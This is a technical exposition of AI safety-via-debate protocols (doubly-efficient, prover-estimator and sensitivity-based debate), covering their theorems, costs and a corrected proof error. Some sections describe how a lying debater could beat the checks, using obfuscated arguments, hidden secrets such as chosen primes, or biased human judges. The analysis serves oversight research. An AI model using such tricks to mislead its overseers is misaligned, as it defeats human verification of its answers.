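The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, whichever answer is correct. Its proof treats a debater whose lies go undetected as running the right program with a slightly wrong oracle.

Let d = 150K. An honest B estimates each probability itself and stops the debate if A's figure is at least 1/(2d) away from its estimate. The verifier rejects A's figure if the survey result is at least 1/(4d) away. With these rules:

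- If A's figure is off by 3/(4d) or more, B almost certainly stops the debate, and the verifier then rejects the figure at least 49 times in 50.
- If it is off by less than 3/(8d), B almost certainly lets it pass, and the error is small enough to tolerate.
- In between, B may do either. If B stops the debate, the verifier again rejects the figure at least 49 times in 50, and if B does not, the error is still below 1/d.

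So if B lets the whole debate run, the transcript is almost certainly one the program could have produced with an oracle within 1/d of the true one. Because the program is K-Lipschitz, the probability of a "yes" at the end differs from the true probability by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

The theorem assumes a program that gives the correct answer with probability greater than 2/3. When the correct answer is "no", the program outputs "yes" with probability below 1/3. The slightly wrong oracle adds at most 1/150, and failures of the checks add at most 1/25 + 1/50, so these bounds sum to exactly 2/5. When the correct answer is "yes", the honest A wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63, rounded down to 3/5 in the theorem.

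The program's errors therefore account for most of the honest side's chance of losing. If the program were right 99% of the time, then by the same calculation the honest side would win at least 94% of debates when the answer is "yes" and 92% when it is "no". Even if the honest side won only 3/5 of debates, the majority verdict of about 130 debates would be right 99% of the time.

### What a constant number of judgements costs

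The resources the three protocols need grow as follows, ignoring constant factors. T is the number of steps in the program, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of an oracle query.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human judgements | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | constant | always |
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | constant | always |
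| Random judgements | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² | at least 3/5 of the time |

With fixed human answers, the constant is a single judgement. With random ones it is very large. When B stops the debate, the verifier takes 192 d² ln 100 samples. For K = 1, d is 150, and the number of samples is

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

These are all answers to one question. At ten seconds each, they would take about 55,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work for one person. For K = 10, the number of answers rises to about 2 billion.

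The verifier needs so many answers because it has to detect very small differences. With d = 150, a survey result that differs from A's figure by 1/600 counts against A. In the paper's example, A says that three quarters of people would see a flaw in a study, and wins if the share of raters who see one is close enough to that. With the theorem's constants, the share must be between 74.83% and 75.17%.

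Running the whole program with human answers would take at most T judgements. For K = 1, the debate therefore saves human effort only if the program makes more than about 20 million queries. The number of judgements the debate needs grows with K², so for large T it saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would give the same certainty with a sixth as many samples, about 3.3 million for K = 1. Doubling the check's tolerance would cut that number to a quarter, but it would also lower the honest side's guaranteed win rate.

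People supply these answers only during training. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without people and trust A's answer unless B objects. The verifier then no longer catches dishonesty, so A's answers are only as reliable as the behavior A and B learned in training.

### The computer-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem for random judgements in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Its constants differ from those in the paper, and the researchers advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version. The figure of 20 million is therefore a fair reading of the published protocol, but it is not a precise measure of what the method needs.

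Irving (2023) posted the central code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. Alice states a probability, and Bob accepts or rejects it. The program calls Vera, the verifier, only after a rejection. The protocol flips the coin itself, so the debaters do not have to supply random numbers. The Lean theorem lists both completeness and soundness as 3/5 because it states each as the honest side's chance of success. When a reader asked about the two figures, Irving replied that they only need to exceed one half.

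According to the *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* page on Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, the project's computer-checked proof covers correctness and counts only oracle queries as time. It also applies the K-Lipschitz condition to one question at a time. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because the guarantee holds for the questions on which a program is stable even if the program is unstable on others.

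Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean proof confirms that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

### Predicting people almost perfectly

One assumption is that the debaters can predict human judgement. In the transcript protocol, a single wrong prediction is enough for an honest A to lose, even if its final answer is right. If A predicts 99.9% of human judgements correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of writing out 1,000 judgements without a mistake, and an opponent with unlimited computation would find any mistake.

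When judgements are random, the honest A in the proof estimates every probability to within 1/(8d), which is less than a tenth of a percentage point for K = 1. A does this by sampling its own predictions of what people would say, which takes about 80 million samples per step for a program of a million steps. A model that could output the probabilities directly would not need the samples, but it would still need the same accuracy at every step, because B′ can choose where to stop the debate.

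Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may credit AI systems with too much power. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for debaters whose predictions are only approximately right.

Accurate prediction does not help where people are wrong, because their answers count as the truth in the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn in their conference slides that debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

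### Writing out an argument people can check

The other assumption is that the debaters can write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. The verifier reads only a little of it, but A has to write all of it and B has to check it all.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some computations may not be expressible in human-checkable steps. Its answer starts from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both computations, so on this view each has a version in human-checkable steps that is at most polynomially longer.

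But "polynomially longer" can still be far too long. If the human-checkable version takes the cube of the number of steps the AI needs, a computation of 10,000 steps becomes one of 10¹² steps. The post suggests this could easily happen if a model picks up quick rules of thumb from an enormous body of text during training, because a human-checkable defence of one of its answers might then have to be about as long as the text itself.

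A could do less work by writing the short version first and expanding only the step that B disputes. In the post's simplest example, this would reduce A's work to about the square root of the full length. But it fails against obfuscated arguments, because B cannot tell A which step to expand. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only by limiting debates to arguments that both sides can feasibly write out in full.

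### How little the verifier has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures efficiency differently, by how much of a debate the verifier must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a verifier can read and still reach the correct verdict, whatever the dishonest debater does. The count includes bits of both the question and the debate.

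Their first main bound concerns circuits, which are fixed networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. If a circuit with m gates can compute the answer, the verifier has to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts or gives the number of a gate whose value is wrong, which takes log₂ m bits. The verifier reads that number, the gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, this is about 23 bits.

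The same idea works for any debate with an efficient verifier. In a debate of the 2018 kind, the verifier would have to read everything and then do a long calculation. Instead, Alice adds a transcript of that calculation, Bob points to a wrong step in it, and a new verifier checks only that step. So for every question in PSPACE, the number of bits the verifier has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

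Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse. If logarithmic reading is enough for a family of questions, the family belongs to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information supplied for each question length.

This is close to the best possible. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the verifier has to read at least log₂ n bits. A verifier that makes random choices and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

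The verifier needs to read very little of a million-bit question. If the answer depends on every bit, the minimum is 20 queries, each of which reads one bit. The paper concludes that around 20 queries are all that is needed, however complex the problem, but the upper bound is higher and depends on the size of the verifier's circuit. For a question of n bits, where n is a million, the bound is about 43 queries if the circuit has n² gates and about 63 if it has n³.

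These figures count bits read, and the 2026 model has no human-judgement oracle, so they do not replace the 20 million judgements. The model also places no limit on the debaters' computation. This hardly matters for circuits of manageable size, because both honest strategies only have to evaluate the circuit. For the hardest questions in PSPACE, however, the honest debater again has to do exponential work, as in the 2018 protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether reading a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computation or the verdict depends on human judgement.

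## An honest reply to each opponent: prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate works only if both debaters can write out the whole argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to debates that expand only the part in dispute, but give the second debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable the subclaims are instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to say where his estimates are wrong and whether they are too high or too low.

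*Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, gives the example of reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer doesn't know where they are, and the function's author may not either. The reviewer loses if required to name a bug, but can defend their position if allowed to say that each claim about the function is doubtful, because the author cannot show that any particular doubt is misplaced.

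### The rules of a round

Before the debate starts, the protocol fixes the number of levels d and a number ρ ≥ 1 that sets the size of the rewards. Alice first answers the question with "yes" or "no", and Bob states a probability that the right answer is "yes". The protocol then draws "yes" with Bob's probability and "no" otherwise, and Alice gets a bonus of 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.

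The rounds then run from d down to 0. When round k starts, Bob has already stated p_k, his probability for the current claim.

1. Alice says that p_k is too low, about right or too high. Her bet is +1, 0 or −1.
2. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims. A rule agreed in advance turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, for example "all must be true" or "the majority decides".
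3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers, meaning a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the rule, which gives 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". Alice receives her bet times (result − p_k), divided by ρ^k.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. Bob's overall probability for that subclaim becomes p_(k−1).

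In round 0, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice receives her bet times (judgement − p_0). Bob receives the negative of that amount, so the game is zero-sum.

Before round 0, the rewards depend only on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. If he gave a claim 80% but his distribution over its subclaims implies 60%, Alice gains on average by having said "too high". Only the last reward depends on a human judgement, so a debate needs just one such judgement. A copy of Alice that has not seen the rest of the debate provides the evidence for it, so Alice cannot tailor the evidence to the dispute.

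### Stability

Bob can be badly wrong about a claim while being only slightly wrong about each of its parts. Suppose a claim is true exactly when all four of its subclaims are, and all four are true. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is off by 25 percentage points on each subclaim and by 100 points on the claim.

The number ρ limits this growth. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall probability, summed over all combinations of answers to the others. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every joint distribution Bob might give,

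error on the claim ≤ ρ × largest error on any subclaim,

where both errors are distances between Bob's marginal probabilities and the true answers. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims, ρ has to be q, as in the example with four. Majority votes are much more stable. Li and colleagues work out the case in which two thirds of the published papers support a claim and the majority decides. To overturn the vote, a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4 however many papers there are.

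Only honest arguments need to be stable. The guarantee against lies holds even if Alice breaks a false claim into subclaims in the most fragile way she can find.

### The error in the 2025 version

The June 2025 preprint and the forum post describe an older protocol, whose main theorem had an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026, with Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as additional authors.

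In the older protocol, Bob estimated the subclaims one after another, giving each a probability conditional on the answers the protocol had already drawn for earlier subclaims. The definition of stability also used these conditional probabilities. Under this definition, the error on the claim was small if Bob's estimates were nearly right after every possible run of earlier answers. But the honest Alice in the proof saw only the run the protocol had drawn.

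An example with three papers that all support a claim shows the difference. Bob gives a 70% chance that all three are sound, and a 10% chance to each of the three cases in which exactly two are flawed. He therefore gives each paper a 20% chance of being flawed, but he gives a 30% chance that the majority is wrong.

In 70% of draws, all three papers come out as sound. In those draws, Bob's conditional probabilities of a flaw are 20%, 12.5% and 0%, so Alice sees no error above 20 points. If Bob's errors stayed that small after every sequence of results, the majority could be wrong at most 10.4% of the time. But after "sound, flawed", Bob is certain that the third paper is flawed too. Alice rarely sees that sequence, and the correlation in it raises the error on the claim to 30%.

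With marginal probabilities, Bob is off by 20 points on each paper and 30 points on the claim. The error on the claim is 1.5 times the error on each paper, which is consistent with a majority of three true subclaims being 1.5-stable. Bob's errors no longer depend on which answers the protocol draws, so Alice can always pick the subclaim on which he is furthest off.

### Why the honest prover does well against every estimator

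Suppose a claim needs four subclaims, and each subclaim needs four leaves (the smallest claims, which a person can judge). All 16 leaves are true, d is 2 and ρ is 4. Alice correctly answers "yes", and Bob says the probability of "yes" is 0, so Alice gets no bonus. She bets "too low" in every round.

Bob can admit the truth at once or hide his error by spreading it over the parts. If he hides it in round 2, he gives each subclaim a 1 in 4 chance of being false. If he hides it again in round 1, he gives each leaf a 1 in 16 chance of being false.

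| When Bob's error comes out | Size of the error by then | Weight of the reward | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, when he estimates the four subclaims | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Round 1, when he estimates the four leaves | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Round 0, when a person judges one leaf | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Spreading the error over four parts makes it four times smaller, but the next reward has four times the weight, so Bob gains nothing by waiting.

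The same reasoning works for any stable argument. Let e_k be Bob's error on the claim in round k. Alice bets in the direction of the error and then picks the subclaim with the largest error, e_(k−1). By stability, Bob's new distribution implies a probability for the claim that is within ρ × e_(k−1) of the truth. Alice's expected reward in round k is therefore at least

(e_k − ρ × e_(k−1)) / ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

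When we add up these rewards, each term cancels against one from the next round. The remaining sum, plus e_0 from the last round, is e_d/ρ^d. The bonus adds (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) on average. Since ρ is at least 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/64 in the example. Alice gets exactly that if Bob is right from the start.

To use this strategy, Alice must know the true answer to every subclaim she introduces, because otherwise she could not tell which way Bob is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition provable if a single permitted prover can answer all of its subclaims correctly. A decomposition into subclaims that nobody can settle is not provable, even if the original claim is true.

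### A lie with one hidden false leaf

Suppose exactly one of the 16 leaves is false, so the claim is false, but Alice answers "yes". As in the factoring example, the debaters can only guess where the flaw is.

Bob says the probability of "yes" is 0, and Alice gets no bonus. The rest of the debate goes as follows.

- **Round 2.** Bob says that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, with equal chances for each. The rule always gives "false", as Bob said it would, so every bet earns 0. Alice picks a subclaim, which Bob has given a probability of 3/4.
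- **Round 1.** Bob says that all four leaves are true with probability 3/4, and that each is the false one with probability 1/16. The rule gives "true" three times in four, which matches his earlier figure. Any bet earns 0 on average. Alice picks a leaf with probability 15/16.
- **Round 0.** A person judges the leaf. If Alice has bet "too high", she gains 15/16 when the leaf is false and loses 1/16 when it is true. The leaf is false one time in 16, so her average gain is (1/16 × 15/16) − (15/16 × 1/16) = 0. A bet of "too low" reverses the signs and also averages 0.

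The lie earns nothing, while a truthful "no" would have earned the bonus of 1/64. In the 2018 style of debate, Bob could have won only by choosing the false subclaim twice in a row, so Alice would have won 15 times in 16.

Bob's estimates are good only on average. On a single question, the leaf Alice picks is either true or false, and his figure of 15/16 is wrong either way. A prover that always picks the last leaf and bets "too high" gains a lot on about one question in 16 and loses a little on each of the others. So under this protocol a prover gains nothing on average by lying over many questions, but the protocol doesn't show who is right on any one of them.

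### What the theorem guarantees

Both halves of Theorem 6.1 in the corrected paper assume that Alice comes from a set of permitted provers and that the questions come from a fixed distribution.

- **Completeness.** If almost all questions have provable and ρ-stable decompositions, there is one honest prover that, on almost all questions, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against every estimator, of any size.
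- **Soundness.** For every permitted prover, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average payoff over the questions to at most s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance for error.

For completeness, the honest prover is fixed first and then faces every estimator, whereas for soundness the estimator can depend on the prover. Completeness holds for each question, averaging only over the protocol's random draws, while soundness also averages over the questions.

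"Winning" also has a different meaning here than in the earlier protocols, because no verifier names a winner. The theorem compares Alice's average payoff with a threshold of 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover that is always right can reach this threshold, and one that is right 90% of the time can reach at most nine tenths of it, plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could therefore tell from the payoff whether training had worked. This test only works if Bob plays about as well as the estimator in the theorem, because Alice may get a high payoff against a weak Bob just by finding his mistakes.

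With ρ = 4, the threshold is only 1/64 for two levels, 1/4,096 for five and about one in four million for ten, while a single bet in the last round can move the payoff by almost 1. But a debate with a threshold of 1/256 can cover a large argument. Three levels of 99 papers each, with a two-thirds majority at every level, contain 99³ leaves, or about 970,000. If every claim needs all of its subclaims, ρ equals q and this advantage disappears.

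### How the proof builds Bob

In the small example, Bob's estimates are easy to guess because the false leaf is equally likely to be anywhere. For any prover Alice, including one that mixes easy, hard and misleading subclaims, the general proof needs estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth. Bob may be wrong about a subclaim as long as Alice cannot exploit the error.

The proof makes this exact with tests. A test is a small computation that takes the subclaims, Bob's distribution and a set of answers, and outputs a number from −1 to 1. It may also call Alice's strategy. Bob's distribution passes if the average output changes by less than δ when true answers replace answers drawn from his distribution. This idea, called outcome indistinguishability, comes from earlier work on prediction.

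Alice's rewards are tests of this kind, which limits what she can earn. Using the true answers to the subclaims in round k would change her average reward by less than δ. The rule would then give the true answer to the current claim, so her reward would depend only on whether her bet correctly predicts the gap between that answer and p_k. Because p_k came from Bob's distribution in the previous round, which also passed its tests, that reward would average at most another δ. Alice's bets therefore earn at most about 2δ per round on average, and her only other reward is the bonus.

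The proof must still show that a small circuit can produce such estimates. For a fixed Alice, it builds one by online gradient descent, which corrects a guess in small steps.

1. Start by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that tells the current estimates from the true answers by δ or more. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, shift the estimates in the direction that makes this test less successful, adjust them so that they are probabilities again, and go back to step 2.

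A standard regret bound shows that the loop must end. If each correction addresses an error of at least δ, too many corrections would give the estimates more regret, measured against the truth, than gradient descent allows. With the proof's constants, the loop makes at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections. Each correction adds a part to Bob's circuit that calls Alice about 2^q times, so the circuit's size grows with 2^(2q)/δ² but not with the number of permitted provers.

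Nobody can carry out this construction, because step 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims, and no feasible computation can find those answers in an obfuscated argument. The proof uses these answers to show that a small circuit exists, but the finished circuit doesn't need them. In the comments on the forum post, the researcher Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether her reservations about the result came from a concern that the mere existence of small circuits for Bob might be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that her concern had always been which true claims the honest side can defend, and they did not discuss Bob's circuits further.

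The size bound is also larger than the word "small" suggests. In the 16-leaf example, suppose we want a lying prover's payoff to stay low enough to reveal an error rate of 5%. Then η can be at most 5% of 1/64, or about 0.0008, and δ about 0.00016. The bound then allows nearly 6 billion corrections per round, for an argument that a person could check in 16 judgements. The result is useful for much longer arguments, and a real Bob may need far fewer corrections than the worst case. But the factor 2^(2q) rules out wide decompositions. With 99 papers, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a constant that does not grow with the question.

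### Where Bob depends on Alice

Bob's circuit calls Alice's strategy, so it is built around one particular prover. It also depends on her through the subclaims that reach round k, which she wrote and picked in earlier rounds. The proof builds Bob's estimates round by round and averages his errors over the claims that arise when this Alice plays. A different Alice would lead the debate to different claims, on which his estimates may be poor.

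In the 16-leaf example, Bob's estimates suit a prover whose false leaf could be anywhere. Suppose a second prover always puts the false leaf last. It steers the debate to that leaf, bets "too high" and gains 15/16 in the last round, which is 60 times the honest threshold. An estimator built for this prover would give the last leaf a probability of 0, and the gain would disappear. But that estimator would do badly against a prover that always puts the false leaf first.

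Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore choose an equilibrium in which Alice commits to her strategy first and Bob responds. The honest Alice's strategy works against any Bob, so she can go first. Bob has to go second because the construction of his strategy repeatedly plays Alice against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed.

A commenter on the forum post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, which in practice means the same model or a similar one. He thought Alice should be unable to hide things from Bob if Bob can also see her reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, the assumption fails, and she may be able to steer the debate through arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

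Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if human judges are systematically biased, for example if they rate claims that sound negative as improbable. Bob could predict the biased judgements, but they might contradict each other. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could force him to disagree with either the judge or himself. Irving accepted that this is a big issue. He described debate as a fast way of evaluating a huge computation built from human judgements, and if those judgements are biased, the computation may be unsafe even if debate adds no further error.

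### Every approximate equilibrium

Completeness and soundness together limit how often Alice can be wrong in equilibrium. In an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with tolerance α, Bob's reply to any strategy Alice commits to is within α of the best reply, and Alice's strategy is within α of the best she could do given how Bob replies.

Suppose that every question has a provable, stable argument, and that Alice is wrong on a share w of the questions. By soundness, some permitted Bob would hold her to (1 − w)/ρ^(d+1) + η, and the actual Bob does at most α worse. By completeness, she could have earned at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by switching to the honest strategy, so her actual payoff is at most α below that. Putting the two together gives

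w ≤ (η + 2α) × ρ^(d+1).

Theorem 6.2 gives a result of this kind for *every* approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads. It also allows a small share of questions to lack a suitable argument.

The theorem's limit on wrong answers depends on the tolerances η and α. With ρ = 4 and two levels, setting both to 0.0001 limits wrong answers to about 2%. With five levels, the same tolerances give a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. As debates get deeper, both players have to come closer to optimal play for the limit to be useful.

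The theorem does not cover an Alice that chooses at random among many strategies and hides the choice from Bob, unless the permitted set already contains a single prover that behaves this way. Alice may well do that in an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

### Could one estimator serve against all provers?

Soundness would be much more useful if the same Bob worked against every Alice. The minimax theorem is the obvious tool for finding such a Bob, and the payoffs can be put into a suitable form by subtracting from Alice's payoff the amount s/ρ^(d+1) that her correct answers entitle her to. Soundness then means that for each permitted Alice, some Bob keeps the remainder at or below η. If the minimax theorem applied, a single random mixture of Bobs would do this for every Alice.

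The min-max theorem would apply if Bob had a good reply to every *mixture* of provers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that he has a good reply to each individual prover. Skórski (2015) explains why results about efficient algorithms often stop here in *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*. The theorem requires a set that is closed under mixing, but the set of small circuits is not, because a mixture of many small circuits may need a large circuit to run it.

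This difficulty can sometimes be overcome. Skórski's main example is Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, which concerns functions that every small circuit gets wrong on a noticeable share of inputs. These inputs can differ from circuit to circuit, but the lemma gives one large set on which *every* circuit of a somewhat smaller size does hardly better than guessing. The circuits must be smaller because the proof replaces arbitrary mixtures with moderately long ones.

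A similar approach to debate would take a lot of computation and storage. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, prove that a player always has a nearly optimal mixture of about ln(N)/(2ε²) pure strategies, where N is the number of strategies open to the opponent and ε is the permitted loss as a fraction of the payoff range. For provers with a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln(N) is up to about 11 billion. If ε is one thousandth, Bob's mixture may need about 5 × 10¹⁵ estimators. He would run only one of them in each debate, but somebody would have to find and store them all.

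A variant of Barnes and Christiano's recipe also suggests that no bounded mixture would work, at least if Alice can introduce subclaims about her own secrets. The original recipe supports a false claim F with "S" and "if S, then F", where neither debater can settle S. In the variant, Alice secretly chooses two large primes, publishes their product, and lets S be the statement that the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3. Then only Alice knows which of the two assertions is false.

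As far as anyone knows, Bob can't do better than giving each assertion a probability of one half unless he factors the product. Alice picks the false one, bets "too high", and reveals her primes in the next round. With ρ = 2 and two levels, she gains 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is above the threshold of 1/8 for an honest prover.

This does not contradict Theorem 6.1. If Alice is a fixed program that always chooses the same primes for the same question, the Bob in the theorem can call that program and see which assertion it would pick. But a Bob that must face every choice of primes cannot try them all. If the rules allow such subclaims and the secret is as hard to recover as it seems, no single Bob of feasible size can meet the soundness bound against all of these provers, even if it plays at random.

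The trick lets Alice exceed the limit on her payoff, but it doesn't make lying her best policy. If she had truthfully answered "no" and then played the same rounds, she would have earned the bonus of 1/8 on top of the 1/4. But developers could no longer tell from her payoff whether her answers were true. To prevent this, Bob would need to see the random choices Alice has made. That requires more than having the same abilities as Alice, and is close to Irving's condition that Bob can read her context.

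## Honesty as the best strategy on each question: the sensitivity-based protocol of 2026

In prover-estimator debate, Alice decides which subclaim the debate turns to next, so she gains if she secretly knows where the flaw is. A newer protocol replaces her decision with a lottery that Bob runs after she has committed to her answers. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley, and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published it in 2026 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Li, Xun and Chen had earlier found and fixed the error in prover-estimator debate.

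The protocol handles the same questions as prover-estimator debate, those with sufficiently stable arguments. Its guarantee holds on each such question instead of on average. Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters.

### The rules

As before, a debate has d levels, and a rule agreed in advance turns the answers to q subclaims into an answer to the claim. The number ρ now limits how sensitive an argument may be to errors. Alice starts by answering the question "yes" or "no". At each level:

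1. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one "yes" or "no". If the rule does not turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

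After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Suppose a survey's finding counts as sound if the data are genuine and at least two of three reanalyses reproduce it. Alice answers "yes" to all four subclaims. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the result if they all changed. The minimal blocks here are the data answer by itself and any two reanalysis answers.

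Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2018), in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity*, give the standard definition. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B of at least 0, and the fractional block sensitivity (fbs) is the largest possible total:

fbs = max Σ w_B, where the blocks that contain any one answer have a total weight of at most 1.

In the example, the data block can have weight 1 and each of the three pairs weight 1/2, for a total weight of 2.5. Each reanalysis is in two pairs, so the weights of its pairs add up to exactly 1.

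A second calculation puts weights t_i on the answers instead of the blocks:

fbs = min Σ t_i, where the answers in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

Here t_i is 1 for the data and 1/2 for each reanalysis, and the total is again 2.5. The two calculations are dual linear programs, so they always give the same number. Bob draws answer i with probability t_i/Σt_i, which is 2/5 for the data and 1/5 for each reanalysis.

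*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) notes that if block weights could only be 0 or 1, the total would be the ordinary block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. In the example, no lottery over the four answers guarantees that Bob lands on a false answer more than 2/5 of the time, although the ordinary block sensitivity of 2 would suggest he can always do so half the time. For some functions the two measures are much further apart. Ambainis and colleagues construct a family whose fractional block sensitivity is about 0.41 times the 1.5th power of the ordinary block sensitivity.

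Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ. In the survey example, an estimator could assign the data a 40% chance of being false and each pair of reanalyses a 20% chance of both being false. It would then be off by 40 points on every subclaim and 100 points on the finding, 2.5 times as much.

If a rule needs at least h true subclaims and Alice says that m are true, where m is at least h, the sensitivity is m/(m − h + 1). With 99 papers and a majority of 50, the sensitivity falls quickly as the claimed majority grows.

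| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 2.0 |

The sensitivity check therefore makes a liar tell more lies. Suppose only 45 papers support the claim. Without the check, Alice would need to lie about only five others. With ρ = 4, she has to say that at least 66 papers support it, so at least 21 of her answers are false, and Bob picks one of those at least 32% of the time.

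### A debate about a survey

Suppose the survey debate has two levels and ρ = 2.5. The data are genuine, but only the first of the three reanalyses reproduces the finding. The right answer is "no", but Alice says "yes".

She has to lie about both the second and third reanalyses. Lying only about the second would give her the two out of three she needs, but each of her three "yes" answers would then be a sensitive block by itself. The sensitivity would be 3, and she would lose at once.

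Bob now draws a subclaim, with a 2/5 chance of landing on one of the two lies. Say he draws the third reanalysis. Alice breaks it down in the same way: it used the original data, and at least two of its three main tables match the published ones. It did use the original data, but only the first table matches. Alice again has to claim that everything is fine, and Bob again has a 2/5 chance of landing on a lie. He draws the third table. A person compares it with the published one and sees that they differ, so Alice loses.

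The chance of this is 2/5 × 2/5, or 16%. If Bob draws a true subclaim at either level, Alice can defend it honestly and win. If she had answered "no" from the start, she would have won every time. Her honest answers have a sensitivity of 2, because the verdict would change only if one of the failed reanalyses had worked.

An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. Repeating the debate 27 times would expose the lie with probability 99%. Checking all 16 leaves of this survey by hand would take less effort than that, but repeated debate saves work on bigger arguments. An argument with three levels of 99 papers has about 970,000 leaves, and with ρ = 4, 293 debates would expose a lie with the same probability.

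### What the theorems guarantee

The paper proves one theorem for each side.

- **Completeness (Theorem 4.1).** Take any question that has an argument tree Alice can produce, with subclaims she can answer and a sensitivity of at most ρ at every step when the answers are correct. On that question, the honest Alice wins with certainty, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness (Theorem 4.2).** On any question, if Alice's answer is wrong, Bob's lottery makes her lose with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does.

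To prove soundness, suppose Alice is defending a false answer and has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered falsely. Correcting all of them would give the true answer to the claim, which is the opposite of hers, so B is a sensitive block. Its answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1 in Bob's calculation, while all the answers together have at most ρ. Bob thus picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, which leaves Alice with another false answer to defend. After d levels, she is still defending a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

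Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false or how Alice chose them. His probabilities depend only on the rule and on what she has written down, and they work for every possible set of lies, so the same strategy works against every Alice. In the example with the secret primes, Alice asserts two things and only she knows which is false. The rule requires both to be true, so the sensitivity is 2, and Bob tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Knowing which one is false doesn't help Alice, because she cannot influence the coin.

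The guarantee is weak for very long arguments. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice needs about a thousand halvings, each with a sensitivity of 2, and a single debate would have about a 1 in 2^1000 chance of exposing her. Developers have to keep ρ^d small enough that they can run ρ^d debates, which rules out such arguments for both sides.

The completeness proof assumes that nobody cheats on the sensitivity check, but a dishonest Bob could object to a stable argument. To prevent this, Bob must support his objection with a list of sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ. He never needs more than q blocks, and the verifier can test each one by applying the rule once.

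### What each side has to compute

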